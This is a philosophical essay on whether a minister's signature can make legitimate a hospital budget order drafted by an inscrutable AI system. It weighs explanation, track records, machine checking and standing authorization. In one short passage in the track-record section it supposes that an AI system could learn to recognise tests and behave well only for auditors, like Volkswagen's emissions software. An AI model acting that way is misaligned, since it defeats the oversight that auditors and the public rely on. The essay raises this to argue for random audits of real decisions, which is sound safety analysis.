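Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. If someone without authority makes a good decision about you, you may have little to complain of, since you got what you should have got. But the rest of the community still has a complaint, because it has lost its say over who exercises power and how.

This makes the requirement easier to meet. Officials don't have to send everyone an explanation of every decision, as long as they can produce one when asked. They can sometimes explain the decision system instead of the individual decision, depending on the stakes and on what is feasible. A tax office that sends two million assessments could publish its rules, its data and its tests for equal treatment without justifying each assessment.

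The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation. Lazar regards her argument as complementary to his, and both seem necessary for the hospital order. A general account of the formula would let the country judge whether it favours cities, but one town might not learn from it why it lost its ward. With only eighty hospitals, and so much at stake for a few of them, it seems reasonable to expect the ministry to explain each closure.

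Lazar wants officials to disclose, among other things, how easily the result could have been different, including whether a small change in the data would have reversed it and whether the engineers chose arbitrarily among several models that performed about equally well. Suppose one model would close the ward in one town, another would close the ward in the next valley, and an engineer picked the first because it ran faster. To explain the decision honestly, officials would have to admit that there was no good reason why this town lost its ward and the other did not. The towns might reasonably prefer a public lottery to this method.

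Lazar also denies that a good justification is enough. A justification shows that the decision was right, but the public is entitled to know how officials reached it and whether they had the authority to make it. A minister who has only her own reasons for an order that the system drafted seems not to meet this requirement.

It need not be, if she would have refused to sign without those reasons. The reasons then help explain why the order became law, though not why the draft says what it does. If she publishes them and admits that nobody knows how the system arrived at its figures, citizens have a true account of the public part of the decision.

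They might still ask why the order closes their ward and not a similar one elsewhere. If both wards have few births and a larger unit nearby, those facts don't explain the choice, and something improper could have decided it. So her reasons must also cover the comparison. If she can explain every important difference between similar hospitals, the system's hidden reasons matter much less. Otherwise, she has justified closing some wards of that kind without showing that she treated the towns as equals.

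### Explanations that citizens can use

A public explanation can still be useless to most citizens. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that two popular ways of explaining algorithmic decisions can each leave citizens more dependent.

The first kind of explanation tells people what would have changed the result. In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", which used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, according to news reports, and did not show students the evidence against them. Pamuk imagines the government telling a student that she would have kept her visa if she had left out certain phrases. Other students would then know what to avoid, but they would be more afraid to speak, and nobody would know whether the policy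 was justified. Such an explanation helps people get what they want from the state by giving the state more power over how they behave.

The second way is to publish as much as possible about the model. Most people can't interpret this information, so they need experts, who often work for the companies that build the systems. Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county was unusually open, publishing much of its data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while others found disparities in its predictions and concluded that these were smaller in practice only because staff distrusted its advice. The families most affected by the tool have had little part in this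 dispute.

Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system in public, including its purpose, the target it pursues, the trade-offs behind it, and who gains and loses. She contrasts this with a more idealized approach, in which power is legitimate if it can be justified by standards that no rational person could reject. She thinks that approach treats citizens as passive recipients of justifications. She wants officials to defend their choices to actual citizens, who may disagree with one another and can pressure officials or force them out.

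Her best example is the algorithm that Britain used to predict A-level grades after cancelling the exams because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to avoid grade inflation and keep grades in line with past averages, and people could see how those aims led to the result. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education resigned.

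Pamuk uses this case against Lazar. She thinks the algorithm met his criteria, since it had proper authorization, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, although the public rightly found it unfair. But Lazar separates what power is used for from how officials use it, so he can say the algorithm was unjustified even if the procedure was sound. He also wants officials to reveal hidden value judgments, which is close to what she recommends.

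Her proposal helps the minister more than Danaher's argument does. A person can say what target the ministry set, what limits it imposed and which towns lost without following the system's reasoning. The signature would then identify someone who has to defend those choices and whom parliament can force out.

The weakness is that a town could dispute the target but not whether its own closure follows from it. Suppose the target was shorter waiting times, and the system closed a ward in a town where waiting times then rose. The closure might be justified by shorter waits in other towns, or it might be an error. People could trace the A-level algorithm's results to particular choices because it was not a machine-learning system. They may not be able to do this with an inscrutable system, and the town would again need the minister to give reasons for closing its ward.

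### Whether opacity itself does the damage

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies the matter. Volkov accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. For example, a secretive minister might hide a conflict of interest or deprive a town of a fair appeal. But algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards we use for human governments don't apply to algorithms with quite the same force, so those who think rule by algorithms is illegitimate need new arguments.

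If he is right that opacity does no harm by itself, the minister could legitimately sign an order even if nobody could follow the system's reasoning, as long as she fulfilled all her own duties. She would have to hear the towns, disclose what she knew, treat similar hospitals alike and allow appeals.

His point about algorithms helps the minister much less, because she isn't an algorithm. The owner who leaves a guard dog loose by the gate has duties to the postman even though the dog has none, and the ministry likewise keeps its obligations to the towns when it uses a system that has none. If officials owe the public reasons, the minister owes them for any order she signs. A defender of the signature could say that the system is the real decision-maker and has no such duty, but then her signature adds no legitimacy to a decision made by a system nobody elected.

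Lazar would also reject the first part of the argument, since he thinks openness is part of legitimacy and authority. On his view, a secretly appointed litter constable who fines people fairly may violate nobody's rights in any other way, but her authority still fails because nobody can verify it. Volkov could answer that people have a right to know who may give them orders, and that the secret appointment violates this right. They would then disagree less about the minister than it first appears. Both would require her to give the towns whatever explanation she owes them, but they would differ over why its absence matters.

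### Whether anyone has to be able to know

Brinkmann raises a deeper objection. He calls a value transparent if people with average mental capacities can feasibly find out whether something has it, and he argues that legitimacy is not transparent. His main argument is short:

1. A way of exercising power is illegitimate if it is extremely unjust.
2. People with average mental capacities sometimes can't feasibly find out that something is extremely unjust.
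3. So they sometimes can't find out that a way of exercising power is illegitimate.

Brinkmann uses the example of Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college, to show that injustice can be hidden. Smith's tutors are harsher with him than with others and his classmates belittle him, so he does badly and drops out. The dean sees only tough love and banter, and even Smith may come to believe he lacked the talent. As examples of extreme injustice, Brinkmann cites past societies that rested on slavery or colonial exploitation, where some members were in no position to see what was wrong.

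Second, he argues that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticize existing power. If legitimacy had to be visible to everyone, critics could not use the idea to condemn a society whose institutions prevent people from seeing its faults.

Fabienne Peter holds that legitimacy mainly serves to settle what we should do, which it can't do if nobody can tell what is legitimate. Brinkmann replies that it also serves to criticize. Others argue that governments need moral support, which people can give only if they see for themselves that a government deserves it. Brinkmann answers that habit, self-interest and fear also sustain governments. He adds that a government which abolished patriarchy might be legitimate even if some sexists could not see why. He also rejects the narrower requirement that only reasonable people be able to see that a government is legitimate. The dean is reasonable in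 the ordinary sense, and a definition strict enough to exclude him risks assuming what it is supposed to prove.

If an order can be legitimate even when no citizen could ever confirm that it is, the minister's signature might legitimize an incomprehensible order. She would still need the right to make the order, and the order could not be extremely unjust, but she would not have to show anyone that it met these conditions. This would remove one of the main objections to the instrumental view.

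Brinkmann's main argument shows that hidden facts can make power illegitimate, but not that officials may keep their reasons hidden. Making reasons public might be necessary for legitimacy even though it never guarantees it. Similarly, the law can require witnesses to a will even though a forgery that no expert could detect can still make the will invalid.

Lazar requires that citizens be able to determine whether officials are using power legitimately. Brinkmann could respond that they can't do this if they can't rule out a hidden injustice. Lazar can answer this objection only by limiting his requirement to what he puts under procedure and authority, such as which rule an official applied, on what evidence and with whose permission. Citizens can check these things without being sure that the result is just.

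The argument about criticism also seems to favour openness. Someone who suspected Smith's college could compare how its tutors treated different students. Critics of the hospital order need similar material, and they have less of it if the ministry withholds its reasons. They will miss some injustices anyway, but that hardly justifies making the others more difficult to find.

Brinkmann himself begins with a case that troubles him. Anthony has to fight in a just war, but only a few politicians and diplomats know why it is just, and they keep the reasons secret. Because those reasons exist, a parliamentary committee could examine them in private. If the minister signs an inscrutable order without finding reasons of her own, a committee may have no reasons to examine.

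## Legitimacy from good outcomes: whether results can stand in for understanding

Even if nobody can give reasons for the hospital order, a committee could examine its results. It could count how many patients waited too long or died and compare these figures with those under the old budgets. On the instrumental view, a decision's legitimacy depends on its results, so a minister who can't explain the order might only need to show that it works.

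### Governments as tools

Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, argues that a society ought to have whichever political system would bring about the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. A system with miserable results could still be the right one if every feasible alternative would do worse. Arneson is a democrat for instrumental reasons. He had already argued in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) that when democracy is legitimate, it is legitimate because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative.

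Arneson imagines five people in danger on a steep mountain, who have to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers and two know nothing about mountains. The novices want an equal say because the decisions affect everyone equally. Arneson sides with the climbers. He thinks nobody has a moral right to take part in a decision if their participation makes it worse and causes serious, avoidable harm to others. A defender of the hospital system could argue that the minister is like the novices, because patients could die if she changes the draft on a hunch.

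But Arneson thinks competence matters only so far as giving power to competent people improves the results, so he does not conclude that they have a right to rule. Experts might write better laws and still leave people worse off, for instance because having the vote makes citizens more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. Lazar cites Arneson for the view that the right to exercise power comes from competence alone, which isn't quite Arneson's position. Arneson also leaves open what counts as a good result, which could be well-being, a fair distribution of resources, or people relating to one another as equals.

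He is judging whole systems of government over time, so his argument doesn't imply that a single order is legitimate whenever it turns out well. An instrumentalist can ask which *practice* of setting budgets works best. The best practice might require ministers to understand what they sign, even if this rule occasionally blocks a good budget, just as airlines require pilots to go through the checklist even on flights where nothing is wrong.

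### Doing better by obeying

Buchanan's car mechanic example illustrates a test from Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Hershovitz (2003) explains in order to criticize in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*. Raz calls the test the normal justification thesis. Normally, someone has authority over you if you are likely to conform better to the reasons that already apply to you by treating his directives as binding than by deciding for yourself what to do. His directives then replace some of your own reasons, rather than adding one more to weigh. Raz adds that directives should be based on reasons that already apply to you.

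In Hershovitz's example, Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine, so he does better by taking what his doctor, Eboo, prescribes. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor himself, and his mother's folk remedies have no authority over him. Eboo might have authority over Dave even if Dave knows slightly more about the illness, because Dave's feelings about his own health could bias his judgment.

The hospital system could pass this test even for directors who have better information about their own hospitals than it does, because each director probably overrates her own hospital's needs. An authority can also pass by solving a coordination problem. People need to drive on the same side of the road, but which side hardly matters, so they do better by following whoever can settle it. Eighty hospitals that share one budget likewise need someone to divide it.

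Arneson similarly explains how competence can create a duty to obey. A boatload of refugees sinks near a beach, and only the few sunbathers with lifeguard training can organise an effective rescue. The others have a duty to help and can do so only by following the lifeguards' orders, so they have a duty to obey. By the same reasoning, a director who owes her patients good care might have to follow the system's budgets. But the sunbathers can presumably see who knows how to run a rescue, and the director would need similar evidence that the system is competent.

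Hershovitz objects that Raz's test depends on what an authority tells people to do but not on how it decides. People care how a government decides, whereas a guitar student whose playing improves doesn't care whether the teacher learned to teach from books or from experience. Good laws don't make up for a system that leaves part of the population without a voice, and a fair government can be legitimate even if its results are somewhat worse. For Hershovitz, "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right", although a fair procedure that kept producing disasters could lose its value.

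A defender of Raz's test could say that citizens have reasons to follow a fair procedure and conform to those reasons by obeying its results. Hershovitz answers that the test would then be empty, because it would be compatible with any theory of legitimacy that turned out to be true. A directive about prescription drugs passes Raz's test if it leads people to choose better drugs, whether or not they choose them in the right way.

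This is a good objection to deriving legitimacy from results alone, but it helps the minister less than it seems to. Hershovitz describes a democratic ideal in which people bind themselves, as a football team does when it decides together which tournament to enter. Suppose a booking program fills in the entry form and the captain signs it without knowing anything about the tournament. The form may be valid, but it's hard to say the team decided together.

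Fabienne Peter's *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019) gives expertise a larger role. Peter defends Raz against the claim that expertise is the wrong basis for authority altogether, but she doesn't think good results are enough. Suppose passengers have to leave a plane in an emergency, and a panicking flight attendant shouts random instructions that happen to get them out efficiently. Peter denies that he had legitimate authority. To have it, he would need to be able to identify what the passengers had reason to do, or be ready to defer to someone who could. A lucky result therefore doesn't give an order authority. But a system that sets good budgets year after year is not just lucky, so on this account the minister may defer to it.

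Peter adds that a directive has authority only if it triggers a reason you already have. A rule about which side of the road to use does this, because drivers already have a reason to coordinate. This condition separates authority from good advice. A financial expert who tells you how to save for retirement has no authority over you, even if you would do best by treating her advice as an order.

Peter then argues that expertise soon reaches its limits in politics. Decisions about abortion, climate change or social services involve facts and values that are hard to establish, and people can reasonably contest what the experts say. If authority always required expertise, no government could have authority on such questions. She thinks people's accountability to one another can take the place of expertise. For example, two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and hold themselves to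 the decision without believing it shows who was right. But she also holds that a government loses legitimacy if it disregards available expertise.

This suggests dividing the hospital order into two parts. Experts may know how long patients will wait under a given budget, so the minister may, and perhaps must, rely on a reliable forecast. But expertise gives little guidance on how much one town's loss should count against another's gain, so she needs to settle that through a procedure that makes her answerable to the towns. If she approves the order because of the system's track record, she leaves both parts to the system.

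### A dilemma about the signature

These views create a dilemma for anyone who thinks the minister's signature makes an inscrutable order legitimate:

1. Either good results are enough to make the order legitimate, or they are not.
2. If they are enough, the order would be legitimate without her signature, so the signature is idle.
3. If they are not enough, the order needs something more, and it is unclear what a signature without understanding could add.
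4. So the signature is either unnecessary or no help.

Peter's distinction between advice and authority is a problem for the second step. The system's draft is only advice, however good it is, and hospitals can't coordinate on it until they know it is the budget everyone will follow. They learn this from the minister's signature. But they would know it equally well if a law put the draft into force automatically on 1 January, so they need some official act, but not necessarily a minister's. An instrumentalist could add that suppliers will prepare their drafts more carefully if a minister might refuse to sign, which is plausible as long as ministers sometimes do refuse.

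The third step overlooks what a signature might add even when the minister doesn't understand the order, such as a person whom voters can remove. Suppose waiting times soar, the government loses the election, and the new minister signs whatever the same system produces next. The voters have then replaced the minister without changing how the budgets are set. Removing a minister gives them control over the budgets only if her successor can act differently, such as by changing the system's targets or rejecting its drafts. A minister who sees the effects of each order can choose which ones to reject, while one who sees only the system's record can do little except drop the system.

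The signature also creates a public record of who made the order, when, and under which law. This makes the order's legitimacy easier to check, but a clerk could keep the same record. The record would be more useful if the minister also had to publish the expected waiting times and closures on the day she signed. Critics could then compare these forecasts with what happened, and the ministry couldn't choose its standard of success afterwards. But to publish the forecasts, she would need to know the order's expected effects, as she does with the effects-only order.

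A defender of the signature could also appeal to equality among citizens. The philosopher Niko Kolodny understands social equality partly as the absence of unequal power. In a footnote, Arneson describes an odd consequence of this view. A random process that nobody controlled could settle all political outcomes without violating social equality, because no citizen would have any influence. Citizens need equal influence only if some of them have any. So on this view, an AI system that nobody could influence might respect equality without anyone's signature.

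In any real system, some people have influence that other citizens lack. Engineers choose its data and targets, the supplier can update it, and the ministry picks the supplier. An elected minister can bring this influence under the voters' control only if she finds out what these people chose and can overrule them. If she signs without asking, she gives the engineers' choices the force of law without reducing their influence.

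An election doesn't guarantee equality either. Arneson pictures mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland with a stable Protestant majority that passes laws subordinating Catholics. Every Catholic can vote, but the society is still a rigid hierarchy. Similarly, a minister whose majority comes from the cities could close rural wards year after year.

### Medical treatments that nobody can explain

Lazar thinks that procedures should protect people from decisions that are right only by accident, as well as from wrong ones. He argues that if you don't know how officials make the decisions that affect you, you have to assume a substantial probability that their method is unreliable. Someone who wants results to replace understanding can correctly reply that good evidence of reliability lowers this probability, but such evidence is much easier to get for some decisions than for others.

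The instrumentalist's best example comes from medicine, and Lazar takes it from the philosopher Alex John London. If you had to choose between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that has been shown to work better for unknown reasons, you would choose the second. Doctors have often done the same. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and it's still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory that trials later refuted. A minister who insists on a formula she can follow might also be relying on a plausible but false theory.

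Lazar first replies that this argument risks proving too much, because it would apply to political power in general, and we have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. This reply is unlikely to persuade Arneson, who would keep the dictator if every feasible alternative were worse.

Lazar's better reply is that public decisions often lack the trials, trust and shared interests that protect a patient. Officials tend to use predictive systems in settings too sensitive or complex for controlled trials, and acting on a prediction may change the outcome they are trying to measure. For example, a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as low risk. The rating matched the records, but these patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If hospitals had treated them as low risk, more would have died.

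Lazar concludes that the medical case gives some insight into when we can tolerate opacity. Some public decisions resemble the medical case. If a national screening programme reads mammograms with an inscrutable system, biopsies and later diagnoses can show which patients had cancer, and both the patients and the programme want to find it. The hospital order is harder to test, and the towns' interests conflict.

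The ministry could still run a controlled trial, funding forty randomly chosen hospitals by the new formula and the rest by the old one. Trials suit decisions that governments make often, can reverse, and can see the effects of quickly, such as when to send appointment reminders. They are less suitable for closing wards, because patients who lose their ward will go to hospitals in the other group, which spoils the comparison, and the midwives may not come back if the closure turns out badly. A trial also mainly measures averages, so it could show that waiting times fell overall without showing whether the new formula was fair to a particular town.

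### What a clean record is worth

The minister who signs the track-record order relies on past successes rather than a trial. Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent decisions have all gone well, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 decisions without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

The rule estimates the failure rate at which a system would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. If the system fails with probability *p* on each decision, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system that failed more than 1% of the time would therefore have less than a 5% chance of making 300 decisions without a failure. This doesn't mean that the true failure rate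 has a 95% chance of being below 1%, since that also depends on how reliable we had reason to think the system was beforehand.

A failure rate of 1% might still be too high. If each of the eighty hospitals independently had a 1% chance each year of getting a badly wrong budget, the chance of at least one such budget in a year would be 55%.

The minister has much less evidence than this, because the auditors have approved only five annual orders. The approximation is poor for so few orders, but the exact formula gives a bound of 45%. Five good years therefore don't rule out a system that fails in two years out of five. At one order a year, it would take three centuries of good results to bring the bound down to 1%.

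The hospitals' budgets are not independent, because the same system produced them all. She therefore cannot count each one separately to get 400 successes in five years and a bound of 0.75%. If the system undercounts elderly patients, it will do so at every hospital, and the mistake may not matter until the population ages.

The rule also assumes that future decisions will be like past ones and that auditors recognise a failure when it happens. A system's record over five ordinary years is poor evidence of how it will handle a pandemic. If the system saves money by cutting the training of midwives, the shortage may appear ten years later, after every auditor has counted the cuts as a success. For a decision that nobody has made before, *n* is zero and the rule gives no useful bound.

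The way the ministry chooses a system can also make a record misleading. Suppose twenty suppliers offer systems that each fail 1% of the time. On average, one of the twenty will get through 300 test decisions without a failure. If the ministry buys that one for its clean record, it does no better than picking at random.

Passing tests is even weaker evidence if the system can recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. Such a car could pass 300 tests in a row, which would be good evidence that it would pass the next one but not that it would run cleanly on the road. An AI system could learn to do something similar, without any engineer intending it, if its training rewarded it for satisfying auditors. Auditors can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of real decisions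 after the system has made them.

A track record is most useful for frequent, similar decisions whose results quickly become clear, like forecasting how many beds a hospital will need next week. It is much weaker evidence for an annual order that covers the whole country.

### Checking without understanding

Mathematicians can be almost certain that a result is true without understanding its proof. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone can follow it. For example, in 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that the referees couldn't check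 all of it. In 2014 he and his colleagues completed a formal version, which proof assistants checked in full.

A mathematician can rely on a theorem whose proof she can't follow if a computer program has checked the proof, but she has to understand what the theorem states. If the formal statement leaves out an important condition, the program may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The minister with the effects-only order is in a somewhat similar position.

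A checker of this kind can verify parts of the hospital order. A short program can confirm that the eighty budgets add up to the sum parliament voted and that no hospital loses more than 3%. If the formula is simple enough, it may be possible to prove that the limit holds for any data the hospitals send in, which good results in past years could not establish, however many there were. Machine checking therefore suits rules that people can state exactly, such as spending limits and conditions for receiving a benefit. It would be especially useful for the blind order, because nobody knows its figures in advance.

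Policies as a whole rarely have a comparable checker. A proof's validity depends only on the proof and the rules, but whether a budget is good depends on what patients, nurses and ambulance crews will do, which a program can't work out from the text of the order. Mathematicians can also state exactly what they want to prove, whereas people disagree about what makes a distribution of hospital money fair. If the ministry wrote its own formal definition of fairness, a program could confirm that the order satisfied it, but not that the definition was good.

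A ministry might also ask rival AI systems to review the draft. If two systems each missed 1% of serious errors, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one serious error in ten thousand. But systems trained on similar data probably share some blind spots, and in the worst case the second misses every error the first misses. Their agreement that the draft is sound is therefore only weak evidence that it is.

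Rival review is more useful if the two systems disagree. A rival might propose a budget that keeps waiting times the same but closes two fewer wards. The minister's staff could compare the forecast effects of both budgets without understanding how either system reached its answer. Rival review therefore suits complicated drafts with flaws that are hard to find but easy to recognise, such as a loophole in a tax rule. It offers less protection if the same company supplies both systems.

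### Disagreement about what a good result is

All these methods need some standard of success. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* points out that instrumentalists assume one can identify an ideal outcome independently of the democratic process. This is reasonable for mammograms, since the patient either has cancer or does not. It's much less clear for a hospital budget, because people disagree about whether shorter waits are worth longer journeys.

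Arneson sees a related problem with giving experts more power. A test can pick out people who know the facts and choose effective means to an end, but they could use these abilities for bad ends as easily as for good ones. He thinks nobody knows how to design a neutral test of whether someone can identify what justice requires. The same seems true of AI systems. The ministry can test how well a system predicts waiting times, but not whether it gives the right weight to a small town's loss.

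Arneson also considers giving power to a party committed to a particular conception of justice, such as John Rawls's. He calls this the Bolshevik strategy and admits that its record is horrible. A ministry that told its system to put the worst-off patients first would be adopting a very mild version of it. The minister could say that winning an election entitles her to choose this aim. That's a reasonable answer, but it makes the order's legitimacy depend partly on the election, not only on the results.

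Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, takes an instrumental view, judging political systems by their tendency to make good decisions, but tries to stay impartial between conceptions of justice. In practice, this favours systems that promote the knowledge and moral motivation of those who decide. On this view, results can't easily replace understanding, because the minister's knowledge is part of what makes the political system good. An AI system that gave her accurate forecasts would add to her knowledge, but she would learn very little by signing its orders because the auditors were satisfied.

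The auditors must have used some standard when they approved the last five orders. If they measured waiting times but not journeys, their reports show only that the system kept waiting times down. A town that cares more about journeys could accept every figure in the reports and still deny that the results were good.

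## Authorizing the system instead of each decision

A ministry that measures waiting times and a town that cares about journeys disagree about what hospitals are for. Voters could settle this in advance by agreeing on the aims of the system that would set hospital budgets. They could then learn how well it performs and authorize it for some years. The minister would still sign each order, but her signature would only confirm that the order came from the system the voters chose. People do something similar when they pick a pension fund without approving each share it buys. This is probably the best defence of signing decisions that nobody understands, because it requires people to understand the earlier decision to use the system, not each order it produces.

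### Ends for citizens and means for experts

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Christiano sets out a division of labour of this kind, in which citizens choose the aims of society and the rest of the state works to achieve them. The aims include rights as well as results, and the trade-offs between them. They must be definite enough to guide policy, and they may not conflict with the values behind democracy itself. Christiano leaves the choice of aims to citizens because society does not generally recognise experts on what to aim at. Some people are presumably better at thinking about it, but nobody can identify them in a way that everyone could accept.

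Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, explains that citizens, like consumers, mostly choose between packages of these aims that parties and civic groups put together. Christiano thinks this still leaves citizens "in the driver's seat".

Christiano also argues that a person can be justified in acting without grasping the reasons herself, as we are when we rely on doctors and mechanics. Surveys find that people know no more about the food they eat or the machines they use than about politics, yet they get by reasonably well because they pick up reliable cues from people who do know. Their justification depends on whether society is organised so that the cues tend to be good. A minister could therefore be justified in signing an order she can't understand, if she has good cues about the system behind it.

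A critical blog post, *values only voting* (2017), points out that Christiano limits what voters may vote on but not how much power the government has. The missing limit matters more if a machine chooses the means, because whoever controls the machine holds much of that power.

Christiano now thinks the model is incomplete. If people choose the aims but have no idea whether anyone is pursuing them, their control is badly deficient, so they also need reasonable confidence that the state is doing what they asked. That confidence requires knowledge, which richer and better educated people tend to have more of.

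### Four reasons to trust an expert

Christiano's earlier chapter, *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), describes what could justify this confidence. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) summarizes his account as four mechanisms: solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions.

Solidarity means that citizens can trust experts who share their aims and outlook, as a nurse might trust her union's health economist. An AI system shares no background with her. A supplier could train it on aims that nurses say they hold, but she would need test results to know whether the training had worked. Solidarity was supposed to help people who can't test the experts for themselves.

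Overlapping understanding works as a chain. An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to the public. Each knows less than the one before but enough to catch some mistakes. If the hospital system is inscrutable, nobody can start this chain by explaining its reasoning, but the ministry's staff can still start one by explaining what the order does and how they tested it.

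Competition carries over better. Experts attached to different parties look for evidence that their opponents missed, and the opposition could run its own system to challenge the ministry's. Sanctions carry over partly. An economist who gives bad advice may lose her reputation or her job, and the ministry can likewise cancel a supplier's contract, which gives the supplier a reason to be careful but also a reason to hide failures. Both mechanisms depend on the ability of the people around the system to notice when something has gone wrong.

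Prijić-Samaržija broadly agrees with Christiano but thinks that reliable mechanisms aren't enough if citizens have to trust them blindly. Citizens and politicians needn't understand the experts' theories, but they should have evidence that trusting these experts is reasonable, such as evidence that the experts are honest or that competition and sanctions work. Experts then have what she calls derivative authority, which rests on people's careful judgment that they will do better by trusting the experts than by trusting themselves. On this amended view, a minister who relies on the hospital system must be able to say why her reliance is reasonable. She can begin by citing the auditors' approval, but she should also know what they checked and who would have told her if they had been wrong.

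### Two ways of counting lives saved

This arrangement depends on separating ends from means, which is harder than it looks. Suppose voters tell the system to split an extra €5 million a year between two regions so as to save as many lives as possible. This seems to leave only technical questions.

In the East, where most patients are old, spending *x* million saves 20√*x* lives. The first million saves 20 people, and four million saves 40. In the West, where the money would go to maternity care and road accidents, *x* million saves 10√*x* lives. The people saved in the East live for another 10 years on average, and those in the West for another 40.

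| East / West | Lives saved | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| €4m / €1m | 50 | 800 |
| €2.5m / €2.5m | 47 | 949 |
| €1m / €4m | 40 | 1,000 |

The best split gives the East €4 million if the system counts people saved, but gives the West €4 million if it counts years of life saved. Health economists use both measures, so an engineer could pick either in good faith and consider it a technical setting. But counting years instead of people moves €3 million from the East to the West, and ten more people die. Voters who asked the system to save as many lives as possible might never learn that anyone had made this choice.

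An even split looks neutral, but it values one life saved in the West as much as two in the East. Suppose the system values one life saved in the West as much as *k* lives saved in the East, so that it maximises 20√*x* + 10*k*√(5 − *x*), where *x* is the East's share. At the best split, the last euro adds the same weighted value in both regions, so the West gets *k*²/4 times as much as the East. The shares are therefore equal when *k* is 2.

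This calculation is useful to a minister who can't follow the system, because her staff can work backwards from the split and the forecasts to the implied weight. She can then ask parliament whether it agrees with that weight. But the method needs good forecasts, and it assumes that the system is maximising something of roughly this form. With eighty hospitals and a dozen aims, many different sets of weights would fit the same order.

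Deferring to human experts raises the same problem. The blog *Philosophy, et cetera* (2021) argues that people who defer blindly to scientists also take on the scientists' values without examining them.

Christiano can reply that his model leaves trade-offs to citizens, so experts were never entitled to choose between counting people and counting years. That seems right, but citizens can make the choice only if someone tells them about it. A human economist would probably notice the ambiguity and ask what the voters meant, whereas a system that learned its weights from past budgets might make the choice without anyone noticing. Nobody can list all the trade-offs beforehand, since many turn up only once the work has begun. Voters who authorize a system for several years therefore also need someone to look for such choices and bring them back to parliament.

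### Landru and a vote every fifty years

Slater's thought experiment about Landru, an AI lawmaker, shows how a society might come to authorize a system for everything. Politicians adopt Landru's drafts for a long time, until one politician departs from its advice, with bad results. The scandal outrages citizens, who may also have begun to wonder why they pay politicians at all, and they vote in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically. Landru can then respond to a change in opinion at once, without waiting for an election.

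Slater says it doesn't much matter how the society got there, but the voters in the story make a mistake that real voters might also make. One bad departure from Landru's advice is weak evidence that such departures do harm. Nobody is outraged when a politician overrules a draft and quietly prevents a disaster. By abolishing the politicians, the voters also remove the people best placed to notice Landru's errors.

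On Hobbes's theory, one vote could be enough, if the citizens gave Landru unlimited authority. Slater considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep rule by AI. If that counted as sufficient authorization, he says, such rule would presumably be acceptable. He doesn't name an interval that would be short enough, but he thinks the public can't take part only once, because a society is autonomous only if it keeps making enough important decisions over a long period. He prefers arrangements in which someone else drafts a policy, explains it, and puts it to a vote. His example is the Irish citizens' assembly that helped set the question for the referendum on abortion.

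Fifty years is clearly too long. If people can vote from the age of eighteen, nobody under sixty-eight will have had a say about Landru just before the second vote. A vote every four years would solve this problem, but it would still cover hospitals, prisons, taxes and defence in a single question, so a citizen who likes Landru's hospitals and hates its prisons would have no way to say so. Ordinary elections also bundle issues, but parties offer different bundles, and people can put pressure on a minister between elections.

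### What a standing authorization would need

A standing authorization is approval of a system or office for a period, including decisions nobody knows about yet. These cases suggest five conditions for a good one. As with consent, people need to know its scope. It should have a limited term, because new citizens come of age and systems change. Citizens have to be able to understand its aims and the important trade-offs, or they haven't chosen them. They also need a way to notice failure, or they can't have the reasonable confidence that Christiano asks for. And they need to be able to withdraw their approval in practice, because a vote on renewal means little if they can't refuse.

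Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws similar lessons from American administrative law. The paper is only about when people may leave decisions about governing AI to AI systems, but its comparison applies more widely. Congress has long given power to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from their purpose. It must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be very explicit to delegate a question of major importance. Agencies have to give reasons, consider the evidence and let the public comment. Caputo argues that such procedures can partly make up for a lack of understanding, since a judge can check whether an agency gave reasons even if she can't tell whether it reached the right answer.

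One of Caputo's examples is the risk threshold above which an AI developer must run a full safety evaluation. Given clear guidance, an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, while an accountable human might still decide whether to accept it. Caputo would probably want humans to keep more control over matters like the military use of autonomous AI.

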